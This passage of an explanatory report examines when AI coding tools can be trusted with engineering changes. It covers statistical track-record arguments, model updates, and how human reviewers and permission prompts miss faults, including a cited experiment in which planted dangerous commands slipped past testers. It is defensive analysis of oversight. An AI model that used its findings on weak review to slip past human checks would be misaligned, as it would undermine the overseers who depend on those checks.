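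The formula also works for a more modest target. Suppose the pump manufacturer wants 95 per cent confidence that its tool fails on fewer than one display change in 1,000. If the manufacturer is already 90 per cent confident that the tool fails on at most one in 10,000, it needs about 830 clean uses. If it is only 10 per cent confident, it needs about 5,700, nearly twice the 2,995 in the classical calculation. Confidence does not mean quite the same thing in the two calculations, but the comparison shows how much the required number of uses depends on the prior belief. However long the clean record becomes, those prior beliefs can never support a claim that the tool fails less often than one time in 10,000.

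So the company has to justify its prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, developed and verified in similar ways, turned out to be as good as their makers expected. For AI tools that history is short, and most of it concerns models that vendors have since replaced. A company with only benchmark scores should probably start with low confidence and accept that it needs more uses than the classical calculation gives.

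A small doubt about a claimed failure probability can also matter more than the claim itself. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a 90 per cent chance of a failure probability of one in ten million per mission and a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is one in 100. The average failure probability is about one in 1,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. The underlying mathematics goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Running 500 missions without a failure would bring the average down to about seven in a million, if the worse figure is one in 100. A flaw that caused failures less often would take far more missions to rule out.

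The worst-case prior also depends on the claim, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that is worst for the average failure rate is usually too optimistic when used to claim that the rate is below some limit. The company should therefore decide what it wants to claim before it looks for the worst case.

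### Extending use in stages

A tool can be put into use before there is evidence that it will work for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about aircraft. Flight tests might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had by then made over 62 million. The tests cannot support a forecast for the fleet's lifetime, but they may be enough for the few aircraft that fly in the first six months. If those months pass safely, they support a forecast for a larger fleet over the next six.

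*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how large each step can be. The simplest version of the method needs only one prior belief, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a failure. The table applies the paper's results to a tool that has been used 1,000 times without failure.

| Further uses | Prior belief needed for 90% confidence of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
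|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9% | 7.1% | 53% |
| 200 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

A company that thinks its tool is very unlikely to be free of faults can still, after seeing the track record, be 90 per cent confident that the next 40 uses will go without failure. To be equally confident about the next 10,000, it must have been 86 per cent sure that the tool was free of faults before it saw the record, so the record has added very little to its confidence.

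Growing use shortens these periods. Suppose the company is confident about five times as many future uses as it has seen. If it uses the tool at a constant rate, one clean year covers the next five. If use grows steadily from zero, the total grows with the square of the time, and one clean year covers only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a sudden fourfold increase in production after five years cuts the period of confidence from 7.2 years to 4.5. An engineering team that likes its new tool may well expand its use this fast without anyone deciding to.

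A language model is very unlikely to have no faults at all, and Bishop and colleagues make the same point about self-driving systems. They suggest two alternatives to claiming that a system is faultless. The company can claim that the tool fails so rarely that it makes no difference over the period in question. Or it can put a simple safety monitor behind the complicated system and assess whether the two together can fail. The pump manufacturer's script, which compares display labels with an approved list, is such a monitor. There may be a good chance that the tool and the script together never release a wrong label, even though the tool alone certainly would.

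A single failure invalidates this version of the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable for a car early in its life, when a serious accident ought to destroy confidence. It is less suitable for a display tool, since most companies could tolerate an occasional misplaced label. Zhao and colleagues use a version that allows for failures but requires a great deal of driving. In one of their examples with a single fatality, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior.

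### From supervised to autonomous use

Most tools build up their record while people review the work, and it is tempting to conclude that a tool that has done well under supervision can now do without it. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. Under supervision, engineers found few faulty outputs.
2. They found nearly all the faulty outputs there were.
3. The tool will get the same kinds of task when it works alone.
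4. The engineers accepted or rejected the tool's work but did nothing else to improve it.
5. The tool and its settings will stay the same.
6. Therefore the tool will produce few faulty outputs when it works alone.

The log shows how many changes reviewers rejected, but not how many faulty changes the tool made, because a fault the reviewers missed looks the same in the log as a good change. Suppose engineers reviewed 1,000 display changes and rejected 20 as faulty. If they caught 80 per cent of the faulty changes, the tool made 25 and five took effect. Without review, all 25 would have taken effect. The record of five delivered faults in 1,000 changes reflects both the tool and its reviewers, so it is evidence for continuing to use the tool with the same review.

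A falling rejection rate is even harder to interpret. Suppose engineers reject only 10 of the next 1,000 changes. The tool may have improved, or it may equally have made 25 faulty changes again and the reviewers, who had learned to trust it, caught only 40 per cent of them. Then 15 faults took effect, three times as many as before, even though the lower rejection rate looked like progress.

Self-driving cars have long been a public example of this problem. Safety drivers take over when a car makes a mistake, and some authorities publish how often they do. Zhao and colleagues argue that treating this rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Drivers sometimes take over because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a dangerous situation that, by luck, causes no harm. A better car probably also makes its driver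 less ready to step in. Once a company is judged on its takeover rate, it has a reason to lower that rate whether or not the car gets safer.

The premise about tasks fails because engineers choose what to delegate. For example, out of 1,000 display changes, they might give the tool the 800 easy ones, on which it fails 0.5 per cent of the time, and keep the 200 hard ones, on which it would fail 8 per cent of the time. The log would show four failures in 800. If the company then sent every display change to the tool, it should expect 4 + 16 = 20 failures in 1,000, which is four times the recorded rate, even though the tool had not changed. The company can avoid this by limiting autonomous use to the kinds of change that engineers actually delegated, provided it can describe them precisely enough for a rule to identify them.

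Besides accepting and rejecting work, engineers reword requests that the tool has misinterpreted, mention constraints that aren't written down, and stop runs that are heading the wrong way. If the log records only the final version, the tool gets credit for all of this help. The company should record the tool's first submission before anyone corrects it, since that is the version that would take effect if nobody were there.

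The delay before some faults appear also weakens the claim that engineers found the faults. Some come to light only when a customer switches the display to another language or an alarm sounds for the first time. If faults take six months on average to surface, with the same chance in any month, and the tool has made changes at a steady rate for a year, about 43 per cent of its faults are still hidden. The newest changes are the least informative, yet they are logged as successes on the day an engineer accepts them. It would be better to count a change only after it has been in use for a stated time, or to have someone test a random sample of accepted changes much more thoroughly than the original reviewer did.

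A second examination of the tool's first submissions, by independent engineers, is probably the most useful thing the company can add to a supervised record. If the engineers test 300 submissions drawn at random and find six faults, they can estimate the tool's own failure rate at about 2 per cent without relying on what the reviewers caught. The company can also get a rougher estimate by dividing the share of changes that reviewers rejected by the share of planted faults they caught.

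Even if every premise holds, it follows only that the tool's failure rate is low. Whether the company can accept that rate with no one to stop the faults depends on how much harm they do. Two or three wrong alarms per 1,000 changes could be too many.

### When the tool changes

A track record describes the version that produced it. If the vendor replaces the model, the record restarts from zero under strict proven-in-use reasoning, while many users carry on as if nothing had happened. Salako and colleagues call the strict rule too severe, because a small change to a system makes earlier experience less relevant but rarely worthless. It is hard to work out how much that experience is still worth.

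The case is easier when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car with a clean record from autumn and winter that now has to drive in spring and summer. Adverse conditions make up 14 per cent of situations in the colder months and 9 per cent in the warmer ones, which they take as grounds for 90 per cent confidence that the car will be at least as safe. On that basis, 1,000 clean situations from the colder months can replace about 120 in the warmer ones. Further driving in the colder months adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the warmer months are safer. The pump manufacturer would be in a similar position if it moved an unchanged tool from one pump's display to another's, although the ratio would be different.

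Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but Zhao and colleagues had already applied similar reasoning to them. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as an average driver. How many more miles the new version needs depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. The last column applies the same formula to the pump manufacturer's tool after 830 clean uses.

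| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles for the car | Further clean uses for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 240 |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 2,200 |

The bottom row is far higher than the 830 uses the old version needed because the company began with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. If it has independent grounds for the same 90 per cent confidence in the new version, it can start again and needs only 830 uses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions later work that combines both kinds of belief, which helps most when there is little experience of the new version.

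The result then depends on how the company can justify 99 per cent confidence instead of 80. Salako and colleagues describe several arguments that could support such a claim for conventional systems. One is that the developers removed known defects and changed nothing else, although repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Another is that they added an independent protection that can only block dangerous behaviour, so the new system fails only where the old one would have failed too.

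The argument from repairs is weak for a retrained language model, because nobody can show that the rest of the model stayed the same. The argument from added protection works well if the company keeps the model and adds another check that can only reject outputs. It can also help when the model changes, but only if the check is sound. The label script will stop every wrong label from the new model, just as it did from the old one. A test suite that caught 90 per cent of the old model's faults might not catch 90 per cent of the new model's, since the new model may make different mistakes. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about the safety systems in self-driving cars, whose success depends on which of the main system's failures they have to handle.

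Average scores alone do not settle the matter either. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of small open models on the same questions. In the five updates they mainly studied, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each new version also got wrong some questions that the old one had answered correctly. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125, and the new ones failed on 10 to 17 of those. On a second set, the old models solved 121 to 296, and the new ones failed on 17 to 40 of those.

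These models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far weaker than the ones engineers now use, so the rates are weak evidence about a current tool. An update can also break some answers that the old version got right and still be an improvement overall. If the old version made 20 faults in 1,000 changes, and the update fixes 15 of them but introduces five others, the failure rate has halved. But the five new faults may be in places where reviewers had stopped looking because the old version never went wrong there.

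There is also no good way yet to predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including how confident each model was in its answer and how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old one's. No signal worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because switching back also loses answers that the new model had corrected. Most of these signals require access to a model's internal values, which customers of hosted models usually don't have.

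Their basic comparison, though, is easy to copy. The pump manufacturer can take the 498 display changes that the old version got right, give the same requests to the new version and have engineers check the results. If all 498 are still right, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the update breaks no more than about 0.6 per cent of such changes. A rising trend across earlier releases is a much weaker reason to believe that the new version is no worse, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a trend can continue for years without guaranteeing anything about the latest update. Used this way, the old record is a set of realistic test tasks with known answers, and it stays useful however often the model changes.

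For the overpressure code, even this gives the company very little evidence. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, each version will handle about one change, and the forty past changes are too few to make up for that.

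## What human supervision adds

When a company knows little about how well a tool does a task, as with the pump manufacturer's tool and overpressure code, it usually requires an engineer to approve each change. Like any other safeguard, this review misses some faults. If the tool makes 20 faulty display changes in 1,000 and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, four take effect.

This calculation works for past changes but can be badly wrong for future ones, because the 80 per cent is an average over faults that are easy to see and faults that are not. Suppose 16 of the 20 are layout faults, such as a label that overlaps the pressure reading, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of those. The other four are in the alarm logic, where reviewers catch only 20 per cent. The vendor then updates the model, and the new version produces far fewer layout faults but twice as many alarm faults.

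| | Layout faults | Alarm faults | All faults | Faults that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.8 + 3.2 = 4 |
| New version | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.1 + 6.4 = 6.5 |

A company that relied on the old average catch rate would expect two faults to get through. In fact 6.5 do, more than before, even though the tool's failure rate has halved. The catch rate has dropped to 35 per cent, although the reviewers are working the same way. The average also exaggerates the value of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of faults, the expected number that get past both is 0.8 of the old version's 20 faults. Calculating this separately for each kind of fault gives 2.6, because both reviewers tend to miss the alarm faults.

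There is evidence that people tend to miss the same dangerous commands as automatic checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), and an automatic check stopped 937 (89 per cent). At their average rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught only six. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers found between none and all of the planted bugs, depending on how much specialist knowledge a bug required.

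### The argument for a person in the loop

PEGNL, which regulates engineers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, accepts in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that full verification may not be practical for most tools built on language models. To compensate, it expects "a higher degree of human review" and independent verification. This works only if the reviewer can detect the tool's errors, has time to look for them, stays attentive and is free to refuse.

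The less evidence a company has that its tool is reliable, the more of the tool's faults its reviewers need to catch. Suppose the company will tolerate one delivered fault in 1,000 changes. If trials have shown that the tool fails on less than 1 per cent of changes, reviewers need to catch 90 per cent of the faults. If trials have shown only that it fails on less than 10 per cent, reviewers need to catch 99 per cent.

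Forty clean trials would give an upper bound of 7 per cent on the share of the tool's changes to the overpressure code that are faulty. At that rate, with four changes a year and reviewers catching 80 per cent of the faulty ones, a faulty change could still reach the pumps about once in 18 years. If the tool's faults there are of a kind that reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the time, it could happen every four or five years.

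### Detecting the error

People can often tell when an AI is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave participants decision tasks from three datasets, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explaining the AI's recommendations did not improve the teams' performance further, but it made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

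AI coding tools usually attach a summary to each change, such as "Alarm threshold updated as requested, all tests pass." A reviewer who reads this explanation first may look less hard at the code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes an experienced developer who skipped a careful review because the summary was confidently worded. In the same study, some faults did not show up when the program ran, and only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them. Both findings come from participants' own accounts. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that if an AI-written description links a change to the wrong issue and the change's author approves it unread, every later reviewer starts with a false idea of what the change is for.

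Omissions are harder to notice than errors. Siddique cites a study of hazard analysis in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions proposed by ChatGPT-4. Experts can therefore find many errors in what the model wrote, but the figure doesn't show how many hazards the experts and the model both missed. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, who did 19 percentage points worse with AI than without it on work beyond the AI's abilities. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. It is not known whether the remaining mistakes are also harder to see, and the pump manufacturer would have to find out for its own tasks.

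### Having the time

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how a rapid rise in output affects code review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that someone has accepted) within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time output per active developer had roughly doubled. Total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

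| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A reviewer may read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures are not catch rates. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers' capacity for close review had hardly changed.

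The best counterevidence is that quality did not visibly fall. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects. The lost reviews may have been catching little, or better tools and automated review may have made up for them. A web company learns about most of its faults within days, whereas a fault in a pump alarm may go unnoticed until a customer needs the alarm.

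The pump manufacturer can check in advance whether it has enough reviewers. An engineer who spends 15 minutes on each display change can review about 30 in a full working day. If the tool produces 60 a day, either half must wait or the engineer can spend only half as long on each.

### Staying attentive

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems. They found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. A related problem, automation bias, leads people to miss problems the system has not flagged and to follow its advice when it is wrong. It affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. The pump manufacturer therefore can't expect much from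 a procedure that tells engineers to review carefully.

Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Part of the drop may occur because the testers who click fastest probably also get through the most prompts. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so engineers guarding a real test bench would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions in high-stakes changes to production systems.

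In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, though some of these rejections may be a matter of taste. About 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands.

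Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions of experience. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

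That is a reasonable way to supervise work that is easy to undo, but it is still autonomous use. An engineer who interrupts after a command has opened a valve is too late to prevent the damage. The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of faults caught, because about 32 per cent of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

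The evidence on code review is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes made without AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell from an already low 50 per cent or so before such agents were in use to below 30 per cent.

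Reviewers who read AI-written code seem to take it seriously. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people, although this may partly be because the AI-written code needed more work. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they trusted AI-written changes less at first. The greater danger with code may be the changes that nobody reads, but people answer permission prompts without reading them.

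### Being free to refuse

A reviewer's right to refuse is worth little if using it causes trouble. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests were the official measure of success, so a reviewer who blocked one kept a colleague's count lower. The study did not measure whether this influenced anyone. The share of pull requests eventually merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so reviewers had not simply begun to accept everything.

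The timing of review probably matters too. Claude Code's users may reject plans so often partly because refusing a plan takes a minute, while refusing finished work means doing it again. The pump manufacturer can make refusal easier by having an engineer approve the tool's plan for an alarm change before the tool writes any code. It also needs a fallback that allows for the delay after a refusal, because the reviewer will be under pressure to accept a change if a replacement would be due the same evening.

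### The competence shadow

All four conditions appear in Siddique's theory of the *competence shadow*, in which an AI-generated safety analysis narrows an engineer's thinking. Engineers who start from the AI's list of hazards tend to think within its categories. They spend most of their effort checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones. When they think of a hazard the AI did not list, they may doubt themselves and drop it. Managers, having seen the AI finish in minutes, allow less time for the analysis.

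Siddique treats each effect as a multiplier on the engineer's ability to find hazards that the AI missed. Let *a* be the share of hazards that the AI finds, *h* the share that an engineer would find alone, and *s* the share of that ability which survives all four effects. One engineer reviewing the AI's list is then expected to find

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*.

In Siddique's example, the AI finds 65 per cent of the hazards and the engineer alone would find 85 per cent. The four multipliers are 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so *s* is about 0.10. Together, the AI and the engineer find 68 per cent, 17 percentage points less than the engineer would find alone.

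The result can range from 65 per cent, if the engineer adds nothing, to 95 per cent, if the AI's list has no effect on the engineer's thinking. Reviewing the AI's list beats working alone when *s* is above about 0.67. Siddique also calculates that when *s* is 0.10, the AI would have to reach 74 per cent for the review to do no harm, but the paper's own formula gives 84 per cent.

Nobody has measured these multipliers in safety engineering, and Siddique describes the values as illustrative. The 0.3 comes from an estimate that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking. But an engineer who spends 30 per cent of the usual effort on searching will probably find more than 30 per cent of the usual hazards, because engineers find the obvious ones first. The true *s* could well be much higher than 0.10, but whether it is above 0.67 is unknown.

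Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Way of working | Expected share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts, then an engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then a lead engineer merges the results | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis, and the AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| An engineer does the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The comparison is uneven because the 88 per cent figure assumes three engineers, while the 85 per cent baseline assumes one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84 per cent, which is below the baseline. That can't be right, because adding the AI's findings to an engineer's list cannot remove hazards from it.

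The 90 per cent figure assumes that the engineer has the full time for the analysis. Siddique notes that time pressure also affects an engineer who works first, but leaves it out of that formula. If the engineer loses 40 per cent of the time, as in the case where the AI drafts, the figure drops to 67 per cent. With full time in both cases, working first gives 90 per cent and reviewing the AI's draft gives 70 per cent. The theory therefore supports having the engineer go first, but only if the company doesn't use the AI as a reason to shorten the analysis.

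### What a signature establishes

Engineering regulators hold the person who uses the tool responsible. Under PEGNL's guideline, members remain fully responsible for work done with AI and cannot blame the software or use it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. In Alberta, engineers' professional obligations still apply under APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). In the United States, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement.

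Rules like these settle who has the authority to release the work and who is accountable for it, but they don't make the work correct. If an engineer signs off overpressure code with a limit of 26 bar instead of 16, it will be clear who is responsible, but the casing will still burst. Requiring a signature may raise the catch rate indirectly, because it gives people a reason to look for mistakes they would have to answer for. None of the studies above measured the size of this effect, and the finding that instructions do not prevent automation bias is a reason not to count on it.

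PEGNL asks for more than a signature. Members have to test a tool on problems with known answers, find out where it fails, verify its outputs independently, and record the version they used and the checks they made. If someone complains, a committee will consider evidence of that work. An engineer who signed for forty display changes without reading them could not show that anyone had verified them.

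In the United States, *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, is stricter. It requires the engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion, so reviewing documents that someone else has prepared, without involvement in the design, is not enough. The statement does not mention AI, but read literally, it would rule out having a tool produce a whole design for a licensed engineer to check at the end, however careful the check. The rule also has a practical justification, because an engineer who has already worked out how a pump should behave can compare the tool's answer with their own.

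### Measuring the catch rate

The pump manufacturer can measure its reviewers by planting faults among the display changes. An engineer who is not reviewing the changes prepares the faulty versions, keeps a list of them, and makes sure the release system blocks them all, whatever the reviewers decide. As with AI reviewers, the best faults to plant are ones the tool has actually made, such as those independent engineers find when they re-examine its work.

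If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 66 to 90 per cent. Each important kind of fault needs its own sample. If only ten of the 50 were alarm faults and reviewers caught three, the interval for alarm faults would be about 7 to 65 per cent. Reviewers who meet a planted fault in every tenth change will start to expect them, so the company should plant them sparingly over several months.

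Planted faults are especially useful for the overpressure code because it has few real changes. The company can put as many faults as it likes into copies of old code and count how many its engineers find.

The test should also include changes with nothing wrong, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers this way, with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. Other checks stopped some of the defects before review, leaving 47. The model that caught the most found 46 of them but also rejected 40 of the 69 clean changes, although most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses. The researchers also checked the reason given for each rejection. The model cited the planted defect in 44 of the 46 cases, and the other two catches were partly luck. The pump manufacturer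 should ask its reviewers for reasons too.

### Raising it

Having people form their own judgement before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance on AI. Siddique cites research in which measures that force people to think first significantly reduced it. Seeing another opinion first can misdirect even experts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews shifted expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. For an alarm change, the pump engineer could write down when the alarm should sound, with three or four test cases, before opening the code or the tool's summary. For a hazard analysis, the engineer could list the hazards first.

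Smaller changes should also help, because a reviewer can keep all of a small change in mind. AI tools tend to produce larger ones. In the study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others. But if the company splits the work too finely, its engineers will face dozens of approvals a day, the situation in which Anthropic's testers did worst. A sensible unit for the pump display is one change in behaviour, such as a single alarm, together with its tests.

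Separate checking tools can take over the parts of review that people do badly or find dull. Nine developers at AUMOVIO tried the assistant from Zinovyeva and colleagues for two weeks, and ran its checks on both human-written and AI-generated code. Five of the nine said the generated code followed the company's rules most of the time, and one said it always did. Six of eight preferred the faster version, which answered in roughly 15 to 29 seconds instead of about 90. The pump manufacturer should therefore expect its engineers to neglect a slow checker.

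The trial relied on a survey and did not count the faults caught, so it shows that engineers will use a separate checker but not that fewer faults get through. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that code can pass such checks and still do the wrong thing or run too slowly. They also recommend keeping the checker independent of the tool that wrote the code.

A good automatic checker will make the human catch rate look worse. If it stops all 16 layout faults made by the old version of the tool, reviewers see only the four alarm faults, and their measured catch rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent. But the number of faults that take effect also falls, from 4 to 3.2. If reviewers use the time they save to review the alarm logic and catch half of the faults there, only 2 faults take effect.

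## Criteria for autonomous use, supervised use and rejection

To decide how to use its tool, the pump manufacturer needs to consider the consequences of faults as well as failure rates and catch rates. A fault that wastes an hour of work and one that bursts a casing call for different decisions, even at the same failure rate. Engineers who do the work by hand also make mistakes, so rejecting the tool does not eliminate faults. A simple way to choose between autonomous use, supervised use and rejection is to estimate the cost of each per change, including the cost of faults, and pick the cheapest.

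### The cost of each option

All the figures in this model are invented. For one change to the operator display, suppose that:

- a fault that nobody catches costs 50,000 in service visits and corrections;
- a review costs 60, and reworking a change after a reviewer catches a fault costs 200;
- reviewers catch 60 per cent of the faults;
- doing the work by hand costs 400 more than using the tool, and 1 per cent of handmade changes are still faulty after their own review.

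If *p* is the tool's failure rate, the expected costs are

- autonomous use: 50,000*p*
- supervised use: 60 + *p*(0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50,000) = 60 + 20,120*p*
- manual work: 400 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 900.

| Tool's failure rate | Autonomous use | Supervised use | Manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 80 | 900 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 1% | 500 | 261 | 900 |
| 4.2% | 2,100 | 905 | 900 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 2,072 | 900 |

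Autonomous use is cheapest when the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent, supervised use when it is between that and about 4.2 per cent, and manual work when it is higher. The company would need about 1,490 trials without a failure to justify autonomous use under the zero-failure bound, and 71 to justify supervised use.

The thresholds depend heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers catch only 20 per cent of faults, as they might in alarm logic, the threshold for rejecting the tool falls to 2.1 per cent, but the threshold for autonomous use rises to 0.6 per cent. The autonomy threshold rises because review is worse value at this catch rate, so the company loses less by skipping it, even though the tool is no safer. Below a catch rate of about 7 per cent, supervised use is never the cheapest option. A company that gets this result should try to improve its reviews before it abolishes them.

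If an uncaught fault in the overpressure code costs 50 million and the other figures stay the same, autonomous use is cheapest only when the tool fails on fewer than about two changes in a million, because a review costs only 60. Showing such a low rate would take about 1.5 million clean trials, or about 375,000 years at the company's four changes a year. A proof could remove most of the risk of a coding mistake, but to meet a target of two in a million, the company would also have to be almost certain that the specification is right.

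Supervised use of the tool on the overpressure code is better than manual work only if the tool's failure rate, *p*, is below about 2.5 per cent. With losses this large, the other costs hardly matter, so the choice depends on whether fewer faults get past the tool's reviewers (0.4*p*) than remain in handmade changes (1 per cent). The forty past changes cannot support an upper limit below 7 per cent, so on these figures the company should reject the tool for this task. If its engineers get the overpressure code wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, as one would hope, the 2.5 per cent threshold falls too.

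### Which failure rate to use

After 50 clean trials, the company should base its decision on the upper limit of the failure rate, 5.8 per cent, rather than the best single estimate, which is zero. For display changes, a rate of zero would make autonomous use the cheapest option, but a rate of 5.8 per cent would rule out even supervised use. A tool that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a one in five chance of completing 50 trials without a fault, so 50 clean trials do little to exclude a failure rate of that size.

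The two mistakes also differ in cost. If the company lets a tool that fails 3 per cent of the time work alone, each change costs 836 more than it would under supervision. If it supervises a tool that fails only 0.05 per cent of the time, it wastes 45 per change.

A company with a well-founded probability for every possible failure rate could reasonably use a less strict rule. In this model the cost of autonomous use rises linearly with the failure rate, so the company could use the average rate instead of the upper limit. Starting from the uniform prior, the average would fall to 0.2 per cent after about 500 failure-free trials, a third as many as the upper limit requires. But the average depends on the prior, and few companies could defend theirs.

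The 1 per cent fault rate for the company's own engineers is also an estimate and should be treated with the same caution. If it comes from three faults in 300 changes, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent, and the threshold for rejecting the tool would vary with it, from about 2 to about 9 per cent. A company that judges the tool by the upper limit of its estimated fault rate, but its engineers by their observed rate, biases the comparison towards its existing way of working.

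More trials are worth running only if they could change the decision and the resulting saving would exceed their cost. Suppose the company has 299 fault-free trials of display changes, which support supervised use, and wants the further 1,191 needed to justify autonomous use. Marking each trial costs 60, and the company will stop at the first fault. Whether the extra trials are worth their cost depends on the tool's true fault rate.

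| True failure rate | Chance of finishing without a fault | Expected cost of the trials | Saving per change if it succeeds | Later changes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 42,000 | 30 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 89% | 67,000 | 57 | about 1,300 |

At 60 changes a day, the trials would pay for themselves in about 22 working days for the better tool and about 76 for the other. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the company would probably lose money on trials of the second tool, even though autonomous use is the cheaper option for it. The trials are a better investment when the company already has some reason to think the tool is very good.

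### Hard limits

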